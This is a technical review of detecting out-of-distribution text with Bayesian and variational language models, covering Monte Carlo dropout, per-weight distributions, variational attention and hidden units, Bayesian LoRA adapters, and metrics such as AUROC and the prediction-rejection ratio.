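# Detecting out-of-distribution text with variational and Bayesian language models: what uncertainty can and cannot flag

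## What an unfamiliar input is, and what a model's uncertainty measures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from somewhere other than the data a model learned from. It is needed because a trained language model turns any string of text into an output, whether or not it has learned anything relevant. For example, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, trained a German-to-English translation model on 4.6 million sentence pairs and then fed it Dutch. Dutch shares a lot of vocabulary with German, so the input looked plausible on the surface, and the model produced something like English. For a sentence about debtor countries regaining their competitiveness, one output began "The debitenlands were the ones to compete" and then repeated the word "rival" over and over. A human reader would see at once that this is worthless, but a program that passes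 the text on would not catch the error.

Bayesian methods offer a possible warning sign that an input is unfamiliar. They keep a distribution over the model's weights instead of a single setting, draw several versions of the model from it, and check whether those versions agree. Relying on this check requires knowing what counts as unfamiliar and what disagreement measures, and both are less obvious than the Dutch example suggests.

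### Kinds of unfamiliar text

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the stated training data, while an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same one. This is a working definition, and it is disputed. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that there is no universal mathematical definition of an OOD input, and that without one nobody can derive guarantees for a detector. They count any input that is improbable or impossible under the data distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, hold that a rare input can still come from the training distribution, and that detecting it is a separate task called outlier detection. So a German sentence full of mining jargon could be OOD under the first definition but merely unusual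 under the second. OOD inputs are harder to define for language than for most kinds of data, partly because a distribution of natural language is itself difficult to define, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes.

Covariate shift is a change in style, domain or wording that leaves the set of correct answers intact. Some text studies call it background shift, among them *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), which gives the example of film reviews from IMDB against book reviews from GoodReads. For a sentiment classifier, "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, while "movie" has turned into "book". Semantic shift is a change that brings in classes or tasks for which the model has no correct answer available. The example here is an assistant for booking flights that receives a request for meal vouchers.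 The paper makes the distinction formal by splitting the representation of an input $x$ into two parts:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)]$$

The semantic features $\phi_s$ vary with the label, while the background features $\phi_b$ have the same distribution for every label. In real text both often change together, so a shift is named after whichever changes more.

These terms come from classification and fit text generation loosely. Each of the Dutch sentences has a correct English translation, so in a sense only the wording has changed, but the model cannot produce that translation, which sounds more like semantic shift. Neither term covers concept drift, where the text looks the same as before but its correct label has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes how a word that once signalled negative sentiment can become slang for something good. A detector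 that uses only the input has little chance of detecting this change.

Researchers also grade semantic shift as near or far, depending on how closely the unfamiliar text resembles the training data. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) trains a classifier on news headlines from seven categories. Its near-OOD texts are headlines from other news categories and tweets on similar topics. Its far-OOD texts are reviews of films, hotels and restaurants, and non-English text forms a separate group. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) uses a stricter near case. It takes a set of banking requests, treats half of the request types as familiar and holds out the rest.

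Researchers assign these grades by eye, and the grades aren't comparable across papers. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four, from held-out sibling classes to machine-generated gibberish. It classes text from a different dataset and domain as "far", so Baran and colleagues' tweets would probably get a different grade under its scheme.

### In distribution for which dataset?

Xiao and colleagues trained their translator from scratch on a fixed collection of sentence pairs, so "in distribution" had a fairly definite meaning. Most current language models are trained in at least two stages. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge general corpus, and then someone fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller set for a particular task. Whoever fine-tunes the model has the smaller set, but often not the pretraining corpus.

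*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that modern corpora contain trillions of tokens (roughly, chunks of words) and that developers usually share only basics such as the size, cutoff date or main sources. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that training data was among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the indicators and the set of companies also changed, so the drop doesn't only reflect changes in companies' behaviour.

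Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, outsiders often can't tell what text it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of disclosure across 41 model entries from 17 families, warns that fuller documentation of how developers prepared a corpus doesn't necessarily reveal more about where the text came from. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) tries to infer a corpus's contents from indirect evidence, the model's published list of tokens. Even the narrower question of whether test data appeared in training often goes unanswered. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that 23 of the 30 models it examined lacked adequate reporting on this. Outsiders can search some training corpora, however, which allowed Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, to trace a model's outputs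 back to trillions of training tokens.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a pretrained model on banking queries and then gives it a film review. The review is OOD relative to the fine-tuning set but almost certainly familiar from the pretraining corpus, because the web is full of film reviews. A low uncertainty score could be a detector failure if the fine-tuning set defines what is OOD, or an accurate reading of what the model has learned if pretraining data counts too. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) similarly notes that a drop in accuracy on test data may reflect the distance from training and pretraining data combined, and that how to evaluate pretrained models properly remains an open problem. Baran and colleagues' description of their news classifier has the same ambiguity. They built it on RoBERTa, a pretrained model, and describe the non-English tokens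 as ones the model had not encountered before, but they also write that it supports multiple languages.

The name of a dataset should include its date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined pretraining corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that document length, topic mix and grammar drift over the years. Performance fell more when models trained on older text were tested on newer text than in the reverse case.

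The surest way to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a model is to train it on a corpus one controls. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos, and then adds typos to a chosen share of the words. These inputs are clearly unfamiliar to the model, but they are not much like the inputs a deployed model receives.

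### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, the one that fits the training data best. Many other settings might fit about as well. These alternatives give similar predictions on familiar inputs but may disagree widely on unfamiliar ones, where the prediction from the one setting that training found may be close to arbitrary. Xiao and colleagues therefore distrust a high probability from a single trained model.

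A Bayesian model keeps the alternatives. Write $\omega$ for the weights, and $X$ and $Y$ for the training inputs and outputs. The posterior is the distribution over weights after seeing the training data:

$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, p(\omega)}{p(Y \mid X)}$$

The posterior probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to the probability it gives the training outputs, multiplied by its prior $p(\omega)$, which is how plausible the setting was before training. The denominator, called the evidence, is the probability of the training outputs averaged over all settings, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one.

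For a new input $x^*$, the model's prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega_m)$$

Each setting of the weights gives its own prediction, and more plausible settings count more in the average. In practice, one draws $M$ settings from the posterior and takes the plain average of their predictions, as on the right.

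The trouble is the evidence. Computing it means adding up over all possible weights, and for a network with millions of them that is hopeless. Variational inference fits a simple distribution $q(\omega)$, for example an independent bell curve for each weight, to stand in for the true posterior. "Fits" means minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they are identical. At first this looks circular, since the mismatch depends on the posterior and the posterior contains the evidence. But the following identity holds for any $q$:

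$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid X, Y)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The left side of the first line doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the mismatch by the same amount, and we can estimate every term in the ELBO. The first term is higher when weights drawn from $q$ predict the training data well. The second is a penalty that grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed the log of the evidence, which is why its full name is the evidence lower bound.

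The fitted distribution $q$ only approximates the posterior, and it tends to be too narrow. The KL divergence as written penalizes $q$ heavily for covering weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but only lightly for missing weights that are plausible under it. The sampled models therefore tend to be too similar. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that variational methods can underestimate uncertainty and that their score may miss some OOD inputs for that reason. Even an exact posterior would cover only the weights of one chosen architecture, and D'Angelo and Henning note that it leaves out uncertainty about whether the model is correctly specified.

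Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles can produce samples with less computation. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout (the random switching-off of units, normally used only in training) on at test time and treats each run as a sample from an approximate posterior. An ensemble is several copies of the model trained from different random starting points. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) interprets ensembles in the same Bayesian way. The calculations that follow are the same for all of these methods.

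### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the answer itself, and it remains even with the right model. In text, its main source is ambiguity. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial bank, and without context even a perfect translator couldn't be sure which was meant. Only epistemic uncertainty is obviously connected to unfamiliar inputs.

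The usual way to separate them starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, a 50/50 choice between two options has entropy 1 and a certainty has entropy 0. Let $p_m$ be the prediction of sampled model $m$ and $\bar p$ the average of all $M$ predictions. Then:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

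Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the sampled models' individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part. Subtracting this average from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information between the answer and the choice of weights. This measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average, and it is zero exactly when all the sampled models predict the same distribution.

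Take a sentiment classifier with two classes, positive and negative, and three inputs on which the sampled models behave differently.

| Case | Predictions of the sampled models (positive/negative) | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | All 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (b) | Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
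| (c) | All 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The figure 0.08 is the entropy of a single 99/1 prediction: $-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08$ bits. In (b) each model is nearly certain, but the average of the two camps is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.92 bits.

Predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish (a) from (b). D'Angelo and Henning object to using it as an OOD score because it does not separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. In theory, mutual information does separate them. The distinction is less clear in real text. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Don't You Know?* that a question with several valid answers and a question that needs clarifying don't map cleanly onto the epistemic/aleatoric split.

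Case (c), where both quantities are low, is a problem because it includes both familiar, easy inputs that all the models get right and unfamiliar inputs that they all get wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues explain the second kind with the example of a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks. It may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the features that separate the two vehicles happen to match features of the dog, because its training didn't require it to learn the difference between dogs and trucks.

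Something close to this happens with text. Malinin and Gales trained an ensemble of ten English-to-German translation models and fed it sentences that were already in French or German. The ensemble copied the input with high confidence, and its total uncertainty was lower on these sentences than on ordinary English. A detector based on entropy alone would therefore have ranked the French as more familiar than the English. The match with (c) isn't exact, because the copying degraded measures of disagreement much less than it degraded entropy.

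### How to score a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs. In Malinin and Gales's experiments, entropy scores for French input had AUROCs between 0.19 and 0.27, while mutual information reached 0.65 at best. AUROC also depends heavily on how much the OOD texts differ from the ID texts. Baran and colleagues used the classifier's highest class probability as a simple familiarity score and got 0.74 against held-out news categories and 0.97 against IMDB film reviews.

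FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If a translation model's threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ID German sentences and 300 of 1,000 OOD Dutch ones, the FPR@95 is 0.30. Lower values are better. Conventions differ between papers, so readers need to check them before comparing results. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts*, for example, reports FAR95, which is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

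Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time on predictions to which it gives 80% probability. The common version of the measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Good calibration does not ensure good OOD detection, and can even make it harder. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* tests a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews that was slightly more accurate on Yelp's business reviews (94.4%) than on its own test data (93.8%). Its accuracy justified high confidence on the Yelp reviews, but as an OOD score that confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58.

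A performance-retention curve shows how the quality of the remaining outputs changes as one discards the least certain ones. It plots that quality against the fraction of the test set kept. Xiao and colleagues use it because the standard calibration measures for classifiers don't apply to whole sentences. The accuracy-rejection curve, which *CUSP* (2026) defines step by step, shows the same relationship with the fraction discarded on the horizontal axis.

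The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) boils such a curve down to one number:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}$$

The three areas under the curve come from discarding outputs by uncertainty, at random, and by an oracle that discards the worst first. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and a PRR of 0 is no better than random discarding. Goloburda and colleagues stop after rejecting 75% of the outputs because, they argue, nobody would reject everything, while Malinin and Gales replace each rejected output with the reference answer instead of dropping it.

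AUROC and FPR@95, as used here, measure how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The retention curve and the PRR measure how well it separates bad outputs from good ones, wherever the inputs came from. A score can do well on one task and worse on the other, as the translation ensemble of Malinin and Gales shows. Total uncertainty was best at finding poor translations of ordinary English news, with a PRR of 0.46 against 0.29 for the best measure of disagreement. Disagreement was better at spotting English sentences with their words shuffled, reaching an AUROC of 0.97, while total uncertainty got no higher than 0.85.

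## Training a transformer with random weights or hidden units

An ordinary transformer gives one prediction for each input, so a detector based on disagreement needs a way to make the predictions vary. The transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, is a stack of blocks with two parts each. The attention part scores every pair of tokens, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and uses these to mix information between tokens. The feed-forward part then passes each token's representation through a layer of hidden units.

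A transformer's learned weights, its attention weights (which it computes for each input) or its hidden units can be random. The choice affects what disagreement between runs means, but readers can't always tell from a method's name which parts are random. Xiao and colleagues use "Variational Transformer" for a model with random weights, while Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, uses the same name for one with random hidden units.

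### Dropout as a random choice of weights

Dropout switches off each unit with probability $p$ at every training step. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting to zero all the weights that carry its output onward. A random choice of units, known as a mask, is therefore also a random choice of weights. If $V$ is the matrix that training learns for one layer, the weights in use on a given run are:

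$$W = V\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

This defines a distribution $q$ over weights, and training with dropout fits it. Each training step draws a mask and adjusts $V$ so that the masked network predicts the training data better. On average this raises the first term of the ELBO, the fit to the training data. For the penalty term, Cinquin (2021), in *The Bayesian Transformer*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, gives this approximate form for one layer:

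$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{prior}}) \propto \frac{\ell^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|V\|^2 - K\,H(p)$$

Here $\|V\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, $\ell$ is a constant from the prior, $K$ is the number of units and $H(p)$ is the entropy of one mask entry. The first part is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training already includes. Training with dropout and the right amount of weight decay therefore maximises an approximate ELBO, even if the only aim is to prevent overfitting.

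To get each sample at test time, one draws a new mask, runs the input through the masked network and records the predicted probabilities. Strictly, the same mask should apply at every token position within a sample, because otherwise different words pass through different models. Standard dropout layers draw a new mask at each position, and many transformers also apply dropout to the attention weights, which the derivation above doesn't cover. Monte Carlo dropout in a transformer is therefore a looser approximation than the formula suggests.

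The dropout rate is a bigger problem. If $p$ stays fixed, so does $K\,H(p)$, and training has no reason to make the spread of $q$ match the real uncertainty about the weights. Xiao and colleagues state the condition briefly: the Bayesian reading holds when the rate is "tuned correctly". A single linear output shows how much depends on this. Standard implementations divide the surviving units by $1-p$ to keep the average output unchanged, which gives a variance across masks of:

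$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k v_k^2 x_k^2$$

The factor in front is 0.11 for $p = 0.1$ and 1.5 for $p = 0.6$, so the choice of rate alone can change the variance more than thirteenfold. More training data doesn't change this factor, although it should reduce epistemic uncertainty. The rest of the formula depends on how large the inputs and weights are, and doesn't directly measure whether the training set contained anything similar to the input. A deep network is more complicated, but the procedure still doesn't guarantee more disagreement on unfamiliar text.

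Concrete dropout, one of the methods that Cinquin tests, learns the rate $p$ instead. A mask of zeros and ones gives no gradient with respect to $p$, so the method replaces each entry with a value that is nearly always close to 0 or 1 but changes smoothly with $p$. The KL term favours a noisy mask, but the data term usually favours less noise and counts for more as the training set grows, so the learned rate can fall. The method adds one parameter per dropout layer.

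### Can the sampled models still do the task?

Samples from a good posterior should all be plausible models, so a transformer with dropout switched on should still perform its task. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, checked this for 19 models with roughly 4 to 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned each on 800 yes/no items and ran 200 test items through it 100 times at each of several dropout rates. Half the items asked whether an answer fitted a question about a Wikipedia passage, and half asked whether a sentence correctly continued an everyday scene.

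At the usual dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst case was a version of RoBERTa already trained in question answering, whose accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. The masked versions of that model aren't plausible alternatives to it. But such collapses were rare. Averaged over all the models, accuracy on the Wikipedia items fell only from 80.4% to 79.2%, and the fifth-largest overall loss was 4.4 points, or about nine test items.

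Caiado and Hahsler also scored every run separately and then averaged the accuracies. A Bayesian prediction averages the runs' probabilities before scoring, which usually gives better accuracy than a typical single run. So their numbers fairly measure the accuracy of individual runs but probably overstate how much accuracy Monte Carlo dropout loses in practice.

The study's other main claim is that dropout damages memory but mostly spares reasoning. At a rate of 0.6, accuracy on the Wikipedia items dropped to 53.3%, while accuracy on the everyday scenes stayed at about 50%. But the models scored about 50% on those scenes at every rate, including zero, so they had no reasoning accuracy to lose. The size of the memory loss is also uncertain, since the abstract gives 27 points, the results 25.9 and the conclusion 8.7. Raising the rate to 0.6 after training also means sampling from a distribution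 that training never fitted. The study includes no shifted text, so it can't show whether the models disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

### A separate distribution for every weight

The more direct approach gives each weight its own bell curve, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and learns both:

$$\omega_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

All the randomness is in $\epsilon_i$, so gradients can reach $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ just as they reach ordinary weights. This doubles the number of parameters, but it lets the data determine how uncertain each weight is, which dropout at a fixed rate doesn't allow.

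Cinquin found that this posterior worked badly, although in theory it looks like the better one. He trained small transformers to label words with their part of speech, recognise handwritten digits and predict synthetic time series. He tried five posterior shapes: Gaussian, Laplace, logistic, Cauchy and Student's t. With ordinary training, the transformer labelled 97.1% of words correctly, while the five variational versions labelled between 82% and 88% correctly. On the digits, all five were right about 10% of the time, which is what random guessing among ten classes would achieve.

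In Cinquin's experiments, inference over a transformer's weights failed severely only when he trained a distribution for every weight from the start. Restricting these distributions to the attention layer raised accuracy on words to about 96%, still slightly below ordinary training. A Gaussian fitted around the weights after ordinary training reached 95.9% on words. Concrete dropout, which is also a distribution over weights, reached 96.4% on words and 98.1% on digits. Cinquin concludes that inference over the weights works poorly whatever the approximate posterior, but these results don't support so broad a claim.

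The prior seems to be part of the problem. Cinquin collected the weights from 900 ordinary training runs to find a realistic prior, and found that the best shape varied between layers and datasets. Priors based on this analysis improved the log-likelihood by 6% to 33% on digits, but by at most 2% on words. He suspects that the mapping from weights to predictions is the deeper difficulty. A simple Gaussian prior on each weight can imply a strange distribution over the whole network's behavior, and it is hard to choose weight priors that make this distribution sensible.

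He tested OOD detection only on images, measuring how well predictive entropy separated the digits from pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.90 for the ordinary model and between 0.50 and 0.53 for the five variational ones. This is weak evidence against random weights as a warning sign, because those five models hadn't learned the digits and so can't be expected to distinguish them from clothing. The attention-only versions did learn the digits and still scored only 0.78 to 0.83. However, entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty, so these numbers don't test disagreement alone.

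A model with low accuracy could still give useful uncertainty estimates. The Gaussian version was about ten points less accurate than the ordinary word-labelling model, but its entropy was better at picking out ambiguous sentences from a small handmade set, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.62.

### Random attention

Cinquin had more success making the attention weights random. One version adds Gaussian noise to the score for each pair of tokens before the model converts the scores into weights. Another draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to one. The spread can be a learned constant, or a small network can compute it from the scores for each input.

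These models labelled between 96.4% and 96.9% of words correctly, close to the result of ordinary training. On the test with pictures of clothing, the best reached an AUROC of 0.89, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.90. Random attention avoided most of the damage but did not improve detection. Cinquin again tested no shifted text.

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, alter attention in a model that is already trained. Their method keeps dropout on at test time and measures how much each token's embedding, its initial vector of numbers, varies across runs. The average standard deviation over the $d$ coordinates is the token's uncertainty $U$, which then shrinks the attention scores:

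$$U(x_i) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathrm{Std}_m\big(e_{i,k}^{(m)}\big), \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\exp\big(-\lambda\,U(x_i)\big)$$

Here $e_{i,k}^{(m)}$ is coordinate $k$ of token $i$'s embedding on run $m$, $a_{ij}$ is token $i$'s attention score for token $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The default version, shown here, multiplies all of token $i$'s scores by the same factor, so an uncertain token spreads its attention more evenly over the others. Hossain and colleagues instead describe the method as giving less influence to unstable tokens.

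It is also doubtful that $U$ measures lack of knowledge. When dropout at rate $p$ is applied directly to an embedding, a coordinate with value $e$ has standard deviation $|e|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is $|e|/3$ at the $p = 0.1$ used here. Up to sampling noise, $U$ is then a third of the average absolute value of the token's embedding coordinates. Rare words may have unusual embeddings, so $U$ could carry some information about familiarity, but only indirectly. Hossain and colleagues recognise that $U$ might be an artefact of scale and run diagnostics to check.

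In the main results, averaged over three tasks, UAT-LITE lowered the calibration error of BERT, an older pretrained model, from 0.107 to 0.096. This is a 10% reduction, although the abstract reports about 20%. Plain Monte Carlo dropout with the same ten runs lowered the error further, to 0.089. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, reached 0.037 with almost no added computation, while UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as a single ordinary run.

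The ranking was the same on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, when the test genres were absent from training. Calibration error was 0.040 for UAT-LITE, 0.033 for plain dropout and 0.021 for temperature scaling. This is a mild shift, and the models were more accurate on the new genres than on the familiar ones. Hossain and colleagues also used harder shifts, including film reviews, to test whether the method abstains when it should, but they did not test whether its uncertainty separates shifted text from familiar text.

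### Random hidden units

Ruffenach keeps the weights and attention fixed and makes the feed-forward units random. An ordinary unit computes a number from its input. A variational unit computes a distribution, draws a hidden value $z$ from it and turns $z$ into the unit's output. Two distributions are involved, where $x$ is the input to the unit and $h$ a short memory of its earlier states:

$$q(z \mid x, h) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_q(x,h),\ \sigma_q^2(x,h)\big), \qquad p(z \mid h) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_p(h),\ \sigma_p^2(h)\big)$$

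The first is the local posterior, from which the unit draws $z$. The second is the local prior, the unit's expectation before it sees the current input. Both are learned, and training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,h)\,\|\,p(z \mid h)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}$$

The KL term, summed over all units, penalises the model when the input changes the distribution of $z$. If the term falls to zero, the current input has no effect on that distribution, so $z$ carries no information about it. The control term keeps the average squared mean of $z$ within a target range because units can become inactive or unstable. In one run on 10,000 stories, the average squared mean reached 551 in the third layer. A stabilised version reduced it to 14 and predicted almost as well.

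Ruffenach compared small variational and ordinary transformers of the same design on a collection of stories written in response to prompts. With 2,000 examples, the variational model had a cross-entropy of 5.29, compared with 5.54 for the ordinary one. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. The variational model also had a lower calibration error, 0.044 compared with 0.060.

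With about 20,000 examples, the variational model still had lower cross-entropy than the ordinary model (4.66 against 4.78), but it was no longer better calibrated (0.051 against 0.035, where lower is better). The ordinary model started to get worse after its third pass through the data, which is typical of overfitting, while the variational model kept improving. Some of the gain may therefore come from noise acting as a regulariser, as dropout does in ordinary training.

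Random layers can also stop carrying information about the input during training. In one of the larger runs, the KL term was 0.16 in the first layer, 0.19 in the second and only 0.000016 in the third, so the third layer's hidden values were almost independent of the input. In a second run, the same happened to the second layer, and prediction improved slightly. The next-token loss evidently does little to keep these layers active, and a layer whose noise doesn't depend on the input can't help detect unusual text.

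Even when the layer is active, mutual information across repeated runs need not reflect a lack of knowledge. Ruffenach treats it as epistemic, but all the runs use the same weights and differ only in the noise in hidden units, which is not a posterior over weights. Suppose a story continues "She opened the", and the next word is equally often "door" or "letter" in the training data. A random hidden unit could determine which word the model favors, so that half the runs give "door" 99% and half give "letter" 99%. The mutual information is then 0.92 bits, the same as if two equal groups of models with different weights disagreed in this way. Yet the model's average prediction already matches the even split in the data, and more stories would only confirm it.

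The mutual information was lower in the larger comparison (0.136 against 0.183), as one would expect if it measured uncertainty that more data can reduce. But the smaller run also used an extra training aid for the third layer and kept all three layers active, so the amount of data may not explain the difference. Higher values on unfamiliar text would be better evidence, but Ruffenach evaluates only on held-out stories from the same collection.

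### How random-weight models do on shifted text

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, offer an older but more direct test. They compared eight models in three languages, each with its own task and shifted test set. The English models classified voice commands and then received commands outside every known category. The Danish ones found names in news and then in tweets. The Finnish ones labelled parts of speech and then faced hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry. Five of the models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, trained from scratch. The other three were fine-tuned BERT models. The AUROCs for a selection were:

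| Model | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LSTM with a distribution for every weight | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| BERT with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Random weights gave no consistent advantage, partly because some random-weight models had not learned their task properly, as in the ETH experiments. The Finnish LSTM with weight distributions was 27% accurate, compared with 75% for the ordinary LSTM. The English BERT with dropout averaged 45%, while another BERT model reached 79% on the same task. The AUROCs are also inflated, because Ulmer and colleagues report the best of several uncertainty scores for each model. For BERT with dropout, mutual information was the best score only in English.

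Ulmer and colleagues also trained each model on smaller samples of the data. With more data, the pretrained models got better at separating familiar from shifted text, but their uncertainty on shifted text became less predictive of their errors. On Danish, the token-level rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.42 on news and 0.17 on tweets for BERT with dropout, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the ordinary LSTM. They speculate that fine-tuning makes a pretrained model lose features that would have raised its uncertainty.

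The table below compares the methods. In each case, a test with $M$ samples takes about $M$ runs of the model.

| Method | What is random | Extra training cost | Cost at test time | Evidence on shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights, through masks on units | None if the model already trains with dropout | One run per sample | Dutch input to a German translator (Xiao and colleagues); AUROC 0.64 to 0.86 (Ulmer and colleagues) |
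| Concrete dropout | Weights, with a learned dropout rate | One parameter per dropout layer | One run per sample | Images only (Cinquin) |
| Distribution for every weight | All weights, or those of chosen layers | About twice the parameters for the layers covered | One run per sample | AUROC 0.51 to 0.86 for LSTMs (Ulmer and colleagues); images only for transformers (Cinquin) |
| Variational attention | Attention scores or attention weights | Spread parameters or a small network | One run per sample | Images only (Cinquin) |
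| UAT-LITE | Masks on units, whose effect on embeddings adjusts attention | None | 22.7 times an ordinary run with ten samples | Calibration and abstention, but not detection (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Variational hidden units | Hidden values in the feed-forward layers | New units, trained with KL and control terms | One run per sample | None (Ruffenach) |

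## Adding Bayesian adapters to a pretrained language model

Most of the random-weight models in the previous section had at most a few hundred million weights. Current language models have billions, which is far too many for a full posterior. A Gaussian with a covariance for every pair of weights needs about $n^2/2$ numbers, or roughly $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion weights. Treating the weights as independent reduces this to two numbers per weight, but training would still have to fit 14 billion numbers. Cinquin also found that this kind of posterior did badly even in small transformers. The posterior over all the weights also depends on the pretraining corpus, which outsiders rarely have.

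### Making only the adapter uncertain

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over these weights instead of a single setting. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for such methods, describe the prediction as an average over $M$ sampled adapters $\Delta = (A, B)$:

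$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta_m), \qquad \Delta_m \sim q(\Delta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the fine-tuning set and $q$ is the approximate posterior. Every sample uses the same $W_0$. Even 65,536 weights form about 2.1 billion pairs, so all the methods below simplify the posterior further.

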